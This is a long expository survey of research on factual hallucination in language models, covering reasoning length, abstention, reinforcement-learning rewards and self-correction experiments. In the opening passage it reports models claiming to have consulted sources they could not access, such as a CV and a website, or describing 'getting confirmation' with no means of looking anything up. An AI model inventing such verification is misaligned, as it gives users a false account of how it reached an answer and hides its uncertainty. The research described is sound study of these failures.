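The traces suggest how longer reasoning can lead a model to make a false claim instead of abstaining. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered a few possibilities for one SimpleQA question and declined to answer. At high effort on the same question, it tentatively dated a researcher's recognition by AAAI, an association for AI research, to 2005. It then referred to the researcher's CV and a list on the association's website, though it could open neither, and became "fairly sure" of the wrong year.

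Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar with a question about the size of a bail bond in 2006. With 256 tokens, it only planned to look for the figure and answered "I don't know". With 512 tokens, its reasoning summary described "getting confirmation", and it gave a wrong amount. It had no means of looking anything up. As with HW's story about his adopted children, the invented support agrees with the claim, so comparing the two reveals no problem.

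Zhao and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias. They also measured where gpt-oss-20b's final wrong answer first appeared in its traces. On SimpleQA, it appeared on average 46% of the way through at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. Because the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, the answer would usually have appeared after more tokens than at low effort, despite the lower percentage. The amount of text after the answer clearly grew, and the answer recurred more often in that text.

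*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* counted reflections and hesitations in reasoning traces for answers about the technical documents that define internet standards. When a model answered falsely about material its training text had probably covered, its trace contained an average of 9.3 explicit reflections and 28 hesitations such as "but wait", compared with 4.4 and 13 when it answered correctly. The traces for false answers were also longer, but they still contained about 55% more reflections per token.

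These models did check themselves. In the same false answers, they corrected or rejected slightly more than half of the false claims they had introduced into their traces, leaving about three per trace. When the researchers edited traces to remove errors, only 22.5% of the false outcomes changed, perhaps because the models reached the same error another way later in the text.

Missing knowledge may cause both the hesitation and the errors, so the counts don't show that reflection causes errors. Readers can still use a trace full of "maybe" and "but wait" as a warning that the confident final answer leaves out.

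### Some reasoning compared with none

All of those experiments lengthened reasoning that was already switched on. Zhao and colleagues also compared the shortest reasoning with none, or almost none, in six models. The table gives their SimpleQA results and the missed-question hallucination rates calculated from them. Each cell shows the figure without reasoning, then an arrow, then the figure with short reasoning.

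| Model | Right | Wrong | Missed-question hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 31% → 25% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 97% → 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 33% → 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 49% → 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 80% → 31% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 51% → 34% |

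Reasoning doubled GPT-5's accuracy and reduced its false claims. The two Qwen3 models gained no accuracy, but Qwen3-8B's wrong-answer rate fell by 47 points because it abstained instead. The information limit allows this kind of improvement. By contrast, Gemini and Claude answered more questions with reasoning, and many of the extra answers were wrong.

### How reasoning helps a model recall a fact

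A question like "What year was Mary Engle Pennington inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame?" involves no steps to work through, so it is not obvious why reasoning should help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall* with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model can answer with reasoning on or off, so its stored knowledge is the same in both conditions.

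They drew up to 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. If *c* of *n* sampled answers are right, the estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. The fraction is therefore the chance of choosing *k* answers that are all wrong. A model that gets a question right in 5 of 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 5%, a pass@10 of about 42% and a pass@100 of 100%.

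Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both question sets, and the gain often grew with *k*. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of *k*. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning lets a model produce correct answers it would almost never give directly. A high pass@100 can also come from varied guessing, since a hundred different guesses at a year will often include the right one. Lucky guesses are less likely on the other question set, EntityQuestions, because the researchers chose relations with many possible answers, and reasoning raised pass@k there too.

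Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones. Few of the SimpleQA-Verified questions were complex, though, so the comparison is imprecise.

To test how much the content of the reasoning matters, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised single-answer accuracy from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Elsewhere in the paper, the model scores 27.9% and 56.9% with its own reasoning, so the filler produced most of the improvement in single-answer accuracy. The gap between filler and real reasoning was larger when the model had many attempts.

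To check whether the model simply works better in reasoning mode, the researchers also tried writing the sentence only once. Repeating it worked better. Each extra token gives the network another pass through its layers, and the answer can draw on the results through attention. But on SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved only up to about 2,048 tokens of filler, then declined steadily as the researchers extended the filler to 16,384 tokens.

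The filler result counts against one reading of the missing-check hypothesis. "Let me think." contains no claim that the model could compare with another, so the improvement did not come from a written check. The model might still have compared claims in its hidden states.

The content of real reasoning has a second benefit, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. They extracted the facts from each trace, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k and worked much better than filler of a similar length. For example, the model gave the wrong name when asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal, but the right one after a list of the first nine.

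### False facts along the way

Priming depends on facts that the model generates itself, and some of them are false. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check each fact extracted from the reasoning traces. On SimpleQA-Verified, traces with only true facts led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

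Hard questions could produce both false facts in a trace and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. They plotted the accuracy of traces with a false fact against the accuracy of traces without one. If false facts made no difference, the fitted line would have a slope of 1, but the slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. In this comparison the gap was smaller than the raw figures suggest, but it remained. The researchers did not insert the false facts, so they may partly be a sign that an attempt had already gone wrong.

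Keeping only reasoning traces that stated facts, all of which passed the search-based check, raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This check on the reasoning steps came from outside the model, and most errors remained.

### Empty shelves and lost keys

Reasoning can recover only what a model has stored, so its value depends on how many errors come from facts that are stored but hard to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these errors from those caused by missing knowledge. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, and wrote ten questions about each.

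The test for whether a model has stored a fact is generous. The model sees the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and, without reasoning, has to complete the text or answer a question about the fact. It passes if more than half of its gradable answers to either task are right. The test for recall is stricter. Without the surrounding text, the model must answer all four of a fact's ordinary questions correctly. For example, two questions ask in different words where Oasis first played, and two ask which band first played at the Boardwalk.

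By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. With reasoning, they failed to recall 11% to 12%. Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts improved most for the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, rising 20.1 points from 63.3%. For the most-visited fifth, it rose 11.3 points from 84.6%.

Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, and no more than 20% of those they had not stored. This matches the distinction between compute-limited and information-limited questions. It also suggests that strong models have stored more facts than their errors imply, at least about subjects with a Wikipedia page. Even the rare facts tested come from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in training data, so the result is little evidence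 about facts that are unlikely to be in that data, such as a stranger's birthday.

The experiment also provides little evidence about false claims, because Calderon and colleagues scored only answers they could mark right or wrong. They left out abstentions, which together with other ungradable answers made up less than 5% of the total. A model that recalled more facts could look clearly better on this test even if it also guessed more often at the rest.

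### Why the results point in different directions

Much of the disagreement arises because some studies compare reasoning with no reasoning, while others compare long reasoning with short. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 both had their lowest wrong-answer rates with short reasoning. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's rate fell from 82% with no reasoning to 41% with about 300 tokens of reasoning, then rose by more than 15 points as the reasoning grew to about 3,300 tokens. GPT-5's rate fell from 24.5% with no reasoning to 14.9% with short reasoning, then returned to about 24% at high effort, although it also gave roughly twice as many right answers at high effort as it did without reasoning.

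Studies also differ in whether they count the best of many answers or the one answer a user sees. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared individual answers with reasoning on and off. On TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, reasoning changed 11.74% of Qwen3-8B's answers from wrong to right and 7.50% from right to wrong. When asked which country administers Christmas Island, one model correctly answered Australia without reasoning. With reasoning, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Some of these changes are probably due to random sampling, since two answers without reasoning to the same question can also differ.

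Overall, Qwen3-8B was right 56% of the time with reasoning, but for 64% of questions at least one of its two answers, one with reasoning and one without, was right. Comparing the two would reveal many of the disagreements but not which answer to keep. When exactly one was right, the reasoned answer was the right one only 61% of the time.

Studies also differ in whether they measure recall or willingness to abstain. The choice of measure can change whether reasoning appears to help, as GPT-5's results on FRAMES show. Without reasoning, it answered 14.6% of the questions correctly and 10.4% wrongly, and it declined the other 75%. With short reasoning, it answered 64.9% correctly and 15.4% wrongly. Its wrong-answer rate rose by 5 points, and its missed-question hallucination rate (the share of questions it didn't answer correctly that it answered wrongly instead of declining) rose from 12% to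 44%. But the share of its given answers that were wrong fell from 42% to 19%.

Using the computation to sample separate answers gave more consistent results than longer reasoning did. Zhao and colleagues sampled 15 answers to each question from five models and took the most common one, which is a simple consistency check across answers. This reduced wrong answers for every model, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 for the distilled Qwen model. Accuracy mostly stayed the same, and on SimpleQA more than half of the errors each model avoided became abstentions. A mistake early in a long reasoning trace can carry into later lines, but it can't carry into a separately sampled answer.

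### The effect of training models to reason

Reasoning models also differ from ordinary ones in their weights, because developers train them further with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward usually depends on whether the final answer is right. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) argue that this training increases hallucination. They compared six pairs of ordinary and reasoning models on three tests. In TruthfulQA and HalluQA, a judge model decides whether an answer is truthful, and in HaluEval, the tested model picks the true answer from two.

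The table shows three of those pairs, plus GPT-4o and o1, whose scores Li and Ng report separately. Higher scores are better, and the reasoning model's score comes after the arrow.

| Models | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
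| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

The evidence is weaker than the size of these drops suggests. Four of the six pairs use distilled models, which learned from R1's written reasoning rather than through reinforcement learning. Their HaluEval scores are also suspiciously low. Guessing between two answers would score about 50, so a score of 11.6 probably reflects unusable output as well as factual errors. And o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, beat GPT-4o on all three tests.

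How a reasoning model is trained seems to affect how much it hallucinates. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), Zijun Yao and colleagues compared models that had gone through different training stages. Fine-tuning on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning generally reduced hallucination, while distillation alone, or reinforcement learning without the worked examples, tended to increase it. But these training pipelines also differ in their data and starting models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any single stage.

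Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, reviewed 58 sources for stronger evidence of a trade-off between reasoning and factual reliability. None showed that one specified change improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability with everything else held fixed. They treat the question as unresolved, since a lack of matched experiments doesn't show that the training is harmless.

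### Questions about things that don't exist

Reasoning may harm abstention more than accuracy. *AbstentionBench*, a benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, collects many kinds of question that a model should decline to answer. They found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, recombined parts of real names to make more than 60,000 names of things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names that never appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. A model should say that it doesn't recognise the name, so any answer that treats the thing as real counts as a hallucination.

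The two reasoning models Jung and Gonen tested, gpt-oss-20b and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, invented answers more often than most of the ordinary models. But Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model, did so more often than either, supplying a meaning for 87% of the made-up terms. Jung and Gonen did not test the reasoning models before and after their reasoning training, so the differences may come from other features of the models.

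A larger reasoning budget did not make gpt-oss-20b invent more details about made-up terms. It supplied a date for 55% of the terms at low effort and 31% at medium effort, and a place for 73% and 44%. These results cover one model at two settings and exclude cases where it ran out of tokens before answering, which happened often at medium effort. On SimpleQA, however, the same model's wrong answers rose by 25 points between low and high effort. SimpleQA asks about real people and events, so longer reasoning can turn up related facts that make a guess look plausible. There are fewer such facts to find for a made-up term.

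PhantomBench also contains some of the best evidence for a missing relation check. When asked directly whether a made-up term existed, gpt-oss-20b at low effort wrongly answered yes only 4% of the time, yet it gave dates for more than half of the terms. Most of those dates conflict with its answers to the direct question. Asking directly may itself make a "no" more likely, but checking whether a term exists before giving a date would probably prevent many of these inventions.

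### What the reward leaves unchecked

Reinforcement learning could in principle teach a model to check its steps, but a reward for the final answer gives it little reason to. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes a group of traces for each question. Each trace *i* earns a reward *R*ᵢ, and the method calculates its advantage as

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean)/standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training then makes every token in a trace more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

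Suppose two of eight traces reach the right answer and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two right traces have an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. If one of the right traces includes an invented date that didn't affect its answer, training makes that date more likely along with everything else in that trace. Training also makes true statements in the six wrong traces less likely.

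If all eight traces are wrong, every reward is the same and the group provides no training signal. Li and Ng prove a related result, that training does not move a model away from a wrong answer it always gives. This explains how a false answer can survive training, but not why training would create new false answers.

Their remedy adds a reward for each sentence. During training, a separate program compares every sentence of a trace with passages from Wikipedia and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. These scores count towards the trace's total reward. They can also reverse the advantage of individual sentences, so that training makes a false sentence in a successful trace less likely and a true sentence in an unsuccessful trace more likely.

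Li and Ng trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Its score rose from 38.2 to 58.4 on TruthfulQA and from 48.0 to 83.0 on HaluEval, and its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. Training with only the final-answer reward produced lower scores on both HaluEval and mathematics. The added check compares the model's sentences with outside documents during training and does not test whether its claims agree with each other.

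For long answers, Xilun Chen and colleagues' *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) combines rewards for precision, detail and relevance. A reward for precision alone would favour answers that contain very little information.

Rewarding a model only for its final answer can still improve recall if the training questions ask for facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained gpt-oss-20b this way on trivia. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on a set of real Google queries. On SimpleQA it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, too little to rule out chance. The reasoning traces became slightly longer but didn't look better reasoned. Often the trained model stated the right answer sooner.

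Wang and colleagues also kept the final-answer reward but changed which answers are compared. Their method, MARGO, puts six answers with reasoning and two without into the same group. Right answers get a reward of 1 and all others −1, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time with reasoning and 90% without. The average reward is then −0.2 for reasoned answers, 0.8 for direct ones, and 0.05 for the whole group. Before scaling, a right answer reached by reasoning has an advantage (its reward minus the group average) of 0.95, instead of 1.2 in a group where every answer used reasoning. A wrong one has −1.05 instead of −0.8. Training therefore discourages reasoning on questions where direct answers do better.

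Averaged over six sets of factual questions, MARGO raised accuracy from 22.8% to 25.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 27.6% to 29.6% for Qwen3-8B. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data reached 23.3% and 27.9%, respectively. The gains were larger on SimpleQA-Verified, where Qwen3-4B went from 4.1% to 10.0%. MARGO's gains depended on choosing training questions for which reasoning clearly helped or hurt, since training on randomly chosen questions produced almost no improvement.

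None of these three methods rewards abstaining. Under MARGO's reward, "I don't know" scores −1, the same as a false answer, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores −0.8 on average. A model trained this way should learn to guess whenever it has any chance of being right, even if its reasoning about the facts improves.

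## Experiments on self-critique and revision

A longer reasoning trace gives a model room to check its claims but doesn't make it do so. In experiments on self-critique, researchers show a model its own answer, tell it to look for mistakes and let it revise. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information. Self-critique tests the missing-check hypothesis more directly than longer reasoning does.

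### When a second look helps

To correct a mistake deliberately, a model has to detect that its answer is wrong, locate the error and repair it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measures these abilities separately, because a model can have one without the others. In the biography with the 1972 graduation, subtraction shows that there is an error but not which claim is false. Even if a model identified the birth year as the false claim, it might not have the right year in its weights.

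Revision also puts right answers at risk. Let *a* be the model's initial accuracy, *d* the share of its errors that it detects and *r* the share of those that it repairs. Let *f* be the share of right answers that it wrongly flags and *h* the share of those that it then spoils. Revision raises accuracy only if

(1 − *a*)·*d*·*r* > *a*·*f*·*h*.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, detects half of its errors and corrects half of those it detects. It also flags 10% of its right answers as errors and changes 80% of those to wrong ones. Revision then corrects 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 of all answers and spoils 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.064, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78.6%, even though the model is five times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one. At the same rates, revision would help a model that started below about 76%, because it would have more errors to correct and fewer right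 answers to spoil.

Repeated revision doesn't remove this limit. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes Liu and Meng's mathematical model of the process, in which answers switch between right and wrong at fixed rates. In an example where each round corrects 25% of wrong answers and spoils 8% of right ones, accuracy settles at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.08), or 76%, wherever it starts. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that real models' accuracy rarely kept rising after the first one or two rounds and often fluctuated.

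*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) derives an equivalent formula and notes that *r* is close to zero for rare facts that a model never learned. For those facts, detecting errors without an outside source can reduce false claims only if the model abstains. In the example, abstaining on every flagged answer would cut wrong answers from 20% to 10% of the total and right answers from 80% to 72%.

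### Gains that depended on the answer key

Early papers on self-correction reported large improvements. Huang and colleagues repeated some of these experiments in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The tests included GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The model answered, criticised its answer and then answered again. In the version earlier researchers had used, a program compared each answer with the key and stopped the process once the answer was right. In the other version, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

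| Model and test | First answer | Revised with answer key | Revised without key, one round | Revised without key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The models revised only answers that the answer key marked wrong. This sets *f* to zero, so accuracy could not fall. On a multiple-choice test, even guessing at random among the remaining options would be expected to raise accuracy.

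When GPT-3.5 revised its answers without the answer key, its accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell by almost half. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to criticise its answer can push it towards one of them. The wording of the prompt also mattered. After one round, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 84% to 81.5% when it was told its answer could be correct or incorrect, and to 74.5% when it was told to find the problems if its answer was wrong. Each GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo result comes from only 200 questions, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

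Some of the gains that earlier studies credited to self-correction had other causes. On GSM8K, a debate among several copies of a model scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate responses scored 88.2%. In a writing task, the critique prompt gave fuller instructions than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

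### Finding an error and repairing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested whether models had more trouble finding mistakes or fixing them. The leading models of the time struggled to find logical mistakes, even unambiguous ones. When the researchers told them where the mistake was, the models could often correct it, and performance improved across all five reasoning tasks.

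Models may fail to locate an error even when they have a correct solution to compare against. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave models a student's wrong solution and the reference solution, and they still struggled to find the mistake. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, found something similar in models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. They showed each model the right answer to a question it had got wrong and had it write itself a hint that didn't reveal the answer. When the models tried again with the hint, accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percentage points. Longer hints tended to do worse, often because they contained repetition or irrelevant statements.

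Li's results complicate the idea that detection comes before correction. When asked whether its solution was correct, Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong answers to harder GSM8K problems, but it corrected 29% of them when told to check and correct its work. It presumably solved some problems again and happened to get them right without identifying the original mistake. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong answers but corrected only 27%. The 82% may overstate its ability to detect errors, because Li tested it only on wrong answers, and a model that called every answer incorrect would score 100%.

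Li also gave the models hints, which they had generated themselves, about where the error was. With these hints, the share of errors repaired fell from 27% to 15% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude. This is compatible with Tyen's result, since a wrong location could lead a model to revise the wrong step. Li reports that the hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek repaired 8 of its 30 errors with them and 5 without.

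### Tasks where self-correction works

More recent models can improve their answers without an answer key on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of problem. One was SAT, in which a model must choose true or false for each variable to make a logical formula true. Finding such values can be hard, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula. Another was the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions.

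The table gives accuracy before and after revision, and the share of wrong answers corrected and of right answers changed to wrong ones, calculated from the changes that Stav and colleagues report. "Gemini Pro" is Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.

| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT errors repaired | SAT right answers spoiled | HLE accuracy | HLE errors repaired | HLE right answers spoiled |
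|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 50% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 58% | under 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 74% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 68% | under 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini Pro | 97% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

The missing-check hypothesis is best supported on SAT. The prompt contains everything needed to test an answer, and telling the models to review their work removed about two-thirds of their errors on average while turning almost no right answers into wrong ones. Evidently, the models had not fully checked their answers against the prompt the first time.

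On HLE, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones, but their accuracy still rose because they had so few right answers to begin with. Much of the improvement may come from guessing again rather than correcting errors.

Within BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, revision also helped more on tasks whose answers were easier to verify (correlation 0.65). Other language models rated the verifiability, so the exact figure deserves some caution. In the word game Codenames, which has no single correct clue, Claude Haiku changed its first clue on about 99% of turns and its score fell.

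Self-critique can lower accuracy even when answers are easy to check. The Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression that makes 24 from four given numbers, which is trivial to verify. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models criticise and revise their solutions using a method called Self-Refine. On the Game of 24, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 17% to 34%, but DeepSeek-R1's fell from 85% to 52%. Over five sets of puzzles and mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1's mean accuracy fell from 69% to 61% and o3-mini's from 73% to 70%. A reasoning model may already have checked its answer in its trace, so more of its answers are correct before revision and can be made wrong. Some of the falls may also reflect unusable output, since a checklist-based method took o3-mini from 87% to exactly zero on the Game of 24.

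Wan and colleagues got better results by having the model describe the problem's variables and constraints before solving it again, instead of asking it to find faults in its answer. Mean accuracy rose from 30% to 54% for GPT-4o-mini and from 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1.

### Do stronger models repair fewer of their errors?

Li compared three models on 500 GSM8K problems and found that the most accurate one corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. The last column below, calculated from these results, shows the share of its right answers that each model could change to wrong ones before revision lowered its accuracy.

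| Model | Initial accuracy | Errors repaired | 95% interval | Break-even share spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.0% | 5 of 30 (17%) | 6–35% | 1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 (29%) | 22–37% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 45 of 168 (27%) | 20–34% | 14% |

The evidence for a general rule is thin, because the experiments covered three models and included only 30 errors from the strongest, and the intervals overlap. Li attributes the pattern to stronger models making "deeper" errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and most of the rest were failures to set up the problem or reason about it correctly. But each model classified its own errors, which requires the ability to locate mistakes, and these experiments call that ability into question.

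The results of Stav and colleagues suggest that whether stronger models repair a larger or smaller share of their errors depends on the task. On the BBEH questions without multiple-choice options, Gemini 3 Pro Preview repaired about 9% of its errors, while the four weaker models repaired 14% to 24%. On SAT, the weakest model repaired 50% of its errors and the strongest repaired 100%. A strong model may fail to correct its remaining errors if it repeats the misunderstanding that caused them, but may succeed if the question provides a mechanical way to check the answer.

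Whatever the explanation, the break-even column shows that a model already right 94% of the time must keep almost all of its right answers during revision, or its accuracy will fall.

### Checking facts without seeing the draft

Most of these tasks supply the information needed to check an answer. Questions about the world often don't, but a model may still know things that contradict its own answer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, designed a procedure to draw on that knowledge:

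1. The model drafts an answer, such as a list of politicians born in New York City that includes Hillary Clinton.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers those questions. In this case the answer is Chicago.
4. It writes a revised answer that takes the new answers into account, and drops Clinton from the list.

If the draft is still in the prompt during the third step, the model can copy a false claim from it, much as it does when errors snowball. The better versions therefore leave the draft out, and one also puts each question in a separate prompt so that the answers can't influence each other.

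On 56 questions like the one about politicians, Llama 65B listed an average of 2.95 wrong names and 0.59 right ones per question. The best version of Chain-of-Verification reduced the wrong names by 77%, to 0.68, but also reduced the right ones by 36%, to 0.38.

Only about 17% of the names in the original lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. This is strong evidence that some confabulations conflict with information the model has learned, and that a check would catch them. A check can't supply an arbitrary fact that the model never learned.

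Dhuliawala and colleagues also had the model write biographies and measured the share of claims that an automatic fact-checker supported. This was 55.9% for the drafts and 60.8% after verification with the draft in view. Answering each verification question separately raised it to 63.7%, and adding an explicit comparison of each new answer with the draft raised it to 71.4%. That comparison is a relation check, and making it a separate step helped. The average number of claims per biography fell from 16.6 in the drafts to 12.3 after the comparison. Multiplying the averages suggests that unsupported claims fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported ones fell from about 9.3 to 8.8.

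On a harder list task, yes/no questions worked less well than open ones, and the researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes/no question contained. The question "Was she born in New York?", for example, repeats the claim being checked. For very rare facts, a system that could search the web still did better than Chain-of-Verification.

### Errors that seem to come from someone else

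A chatbot's input includes markers that show whether the user or the model wrote each passage. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used these markers to distinguish a failure to check from a lack of knowledge. He put the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. If a model corrects the error in the user's message, it must know enough to correct the same error in its own reply.

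Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply)/(accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

On a set of altered GSM8K solutions, the models reached the right answer on average 88.1% of the time when the error appeared in the user's message, but only 18.3% when it appeared in their own reply. This relative drop of 79% is the blind spot, which averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models and three sets of problems.

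Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised accuracy on the altered solutions from 18.3% to 79.6% and reduced the overall blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with. Tsui attributes the difference to ordinary instruction data, which rarely shows a writer stopping to correct an error. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces that contained corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though few of those traces were about mathematics.

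*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found a less severe problem. On one set of mathematics problems, large non-reasoning models from the Qwen and Llama families recovered from inserted errors about as often as an early reasoning model did. Still, the inserted errors meaningfully reduced the accuracy of every model except DeepSeek-R1.

Inserted errors are easier to correct than those a model makes naturally. Tsui also took errors that small models had made and failed to correct, then presented them as the user's. The models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3% of the factual errors, and Llama 3.1 8B corrected 10.8%. These percentages are minimum estimates of how many errors the models knew enough to correct, and missing knowledge could explain much of the rest.

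Also, every item in the blind-spot tests contained an error, so the tests can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Zhao and colleagues used the same word to make models continue reasoning on factual questions, and accuracy rarely improved.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at attribution. The researchers inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept the cases where the model didn't correct it unprompted. They then told the model to audit its work. In some conditions they also repeated the claim, word for word, as a user message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory.

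In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, at least one such label significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. The most effective label in each of these ten raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. On the mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the false claim when the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it 87% of the time when it also appeared as a memory. Repetition alone doesn't explain these increases, since repeating the claim within Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning raised the rate by only 7 points, which could be chance. Each combination had only 30 problems, all in mathematics or logic.

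The new label hardly changed the accuracy of the final answers, because the models had often recalculated correctly without mentioning the mistake. That may be good enough for a mathematics problem, but every sentence of a biography is part of the answer, so any false claim left uncorrected is an error in the answer.

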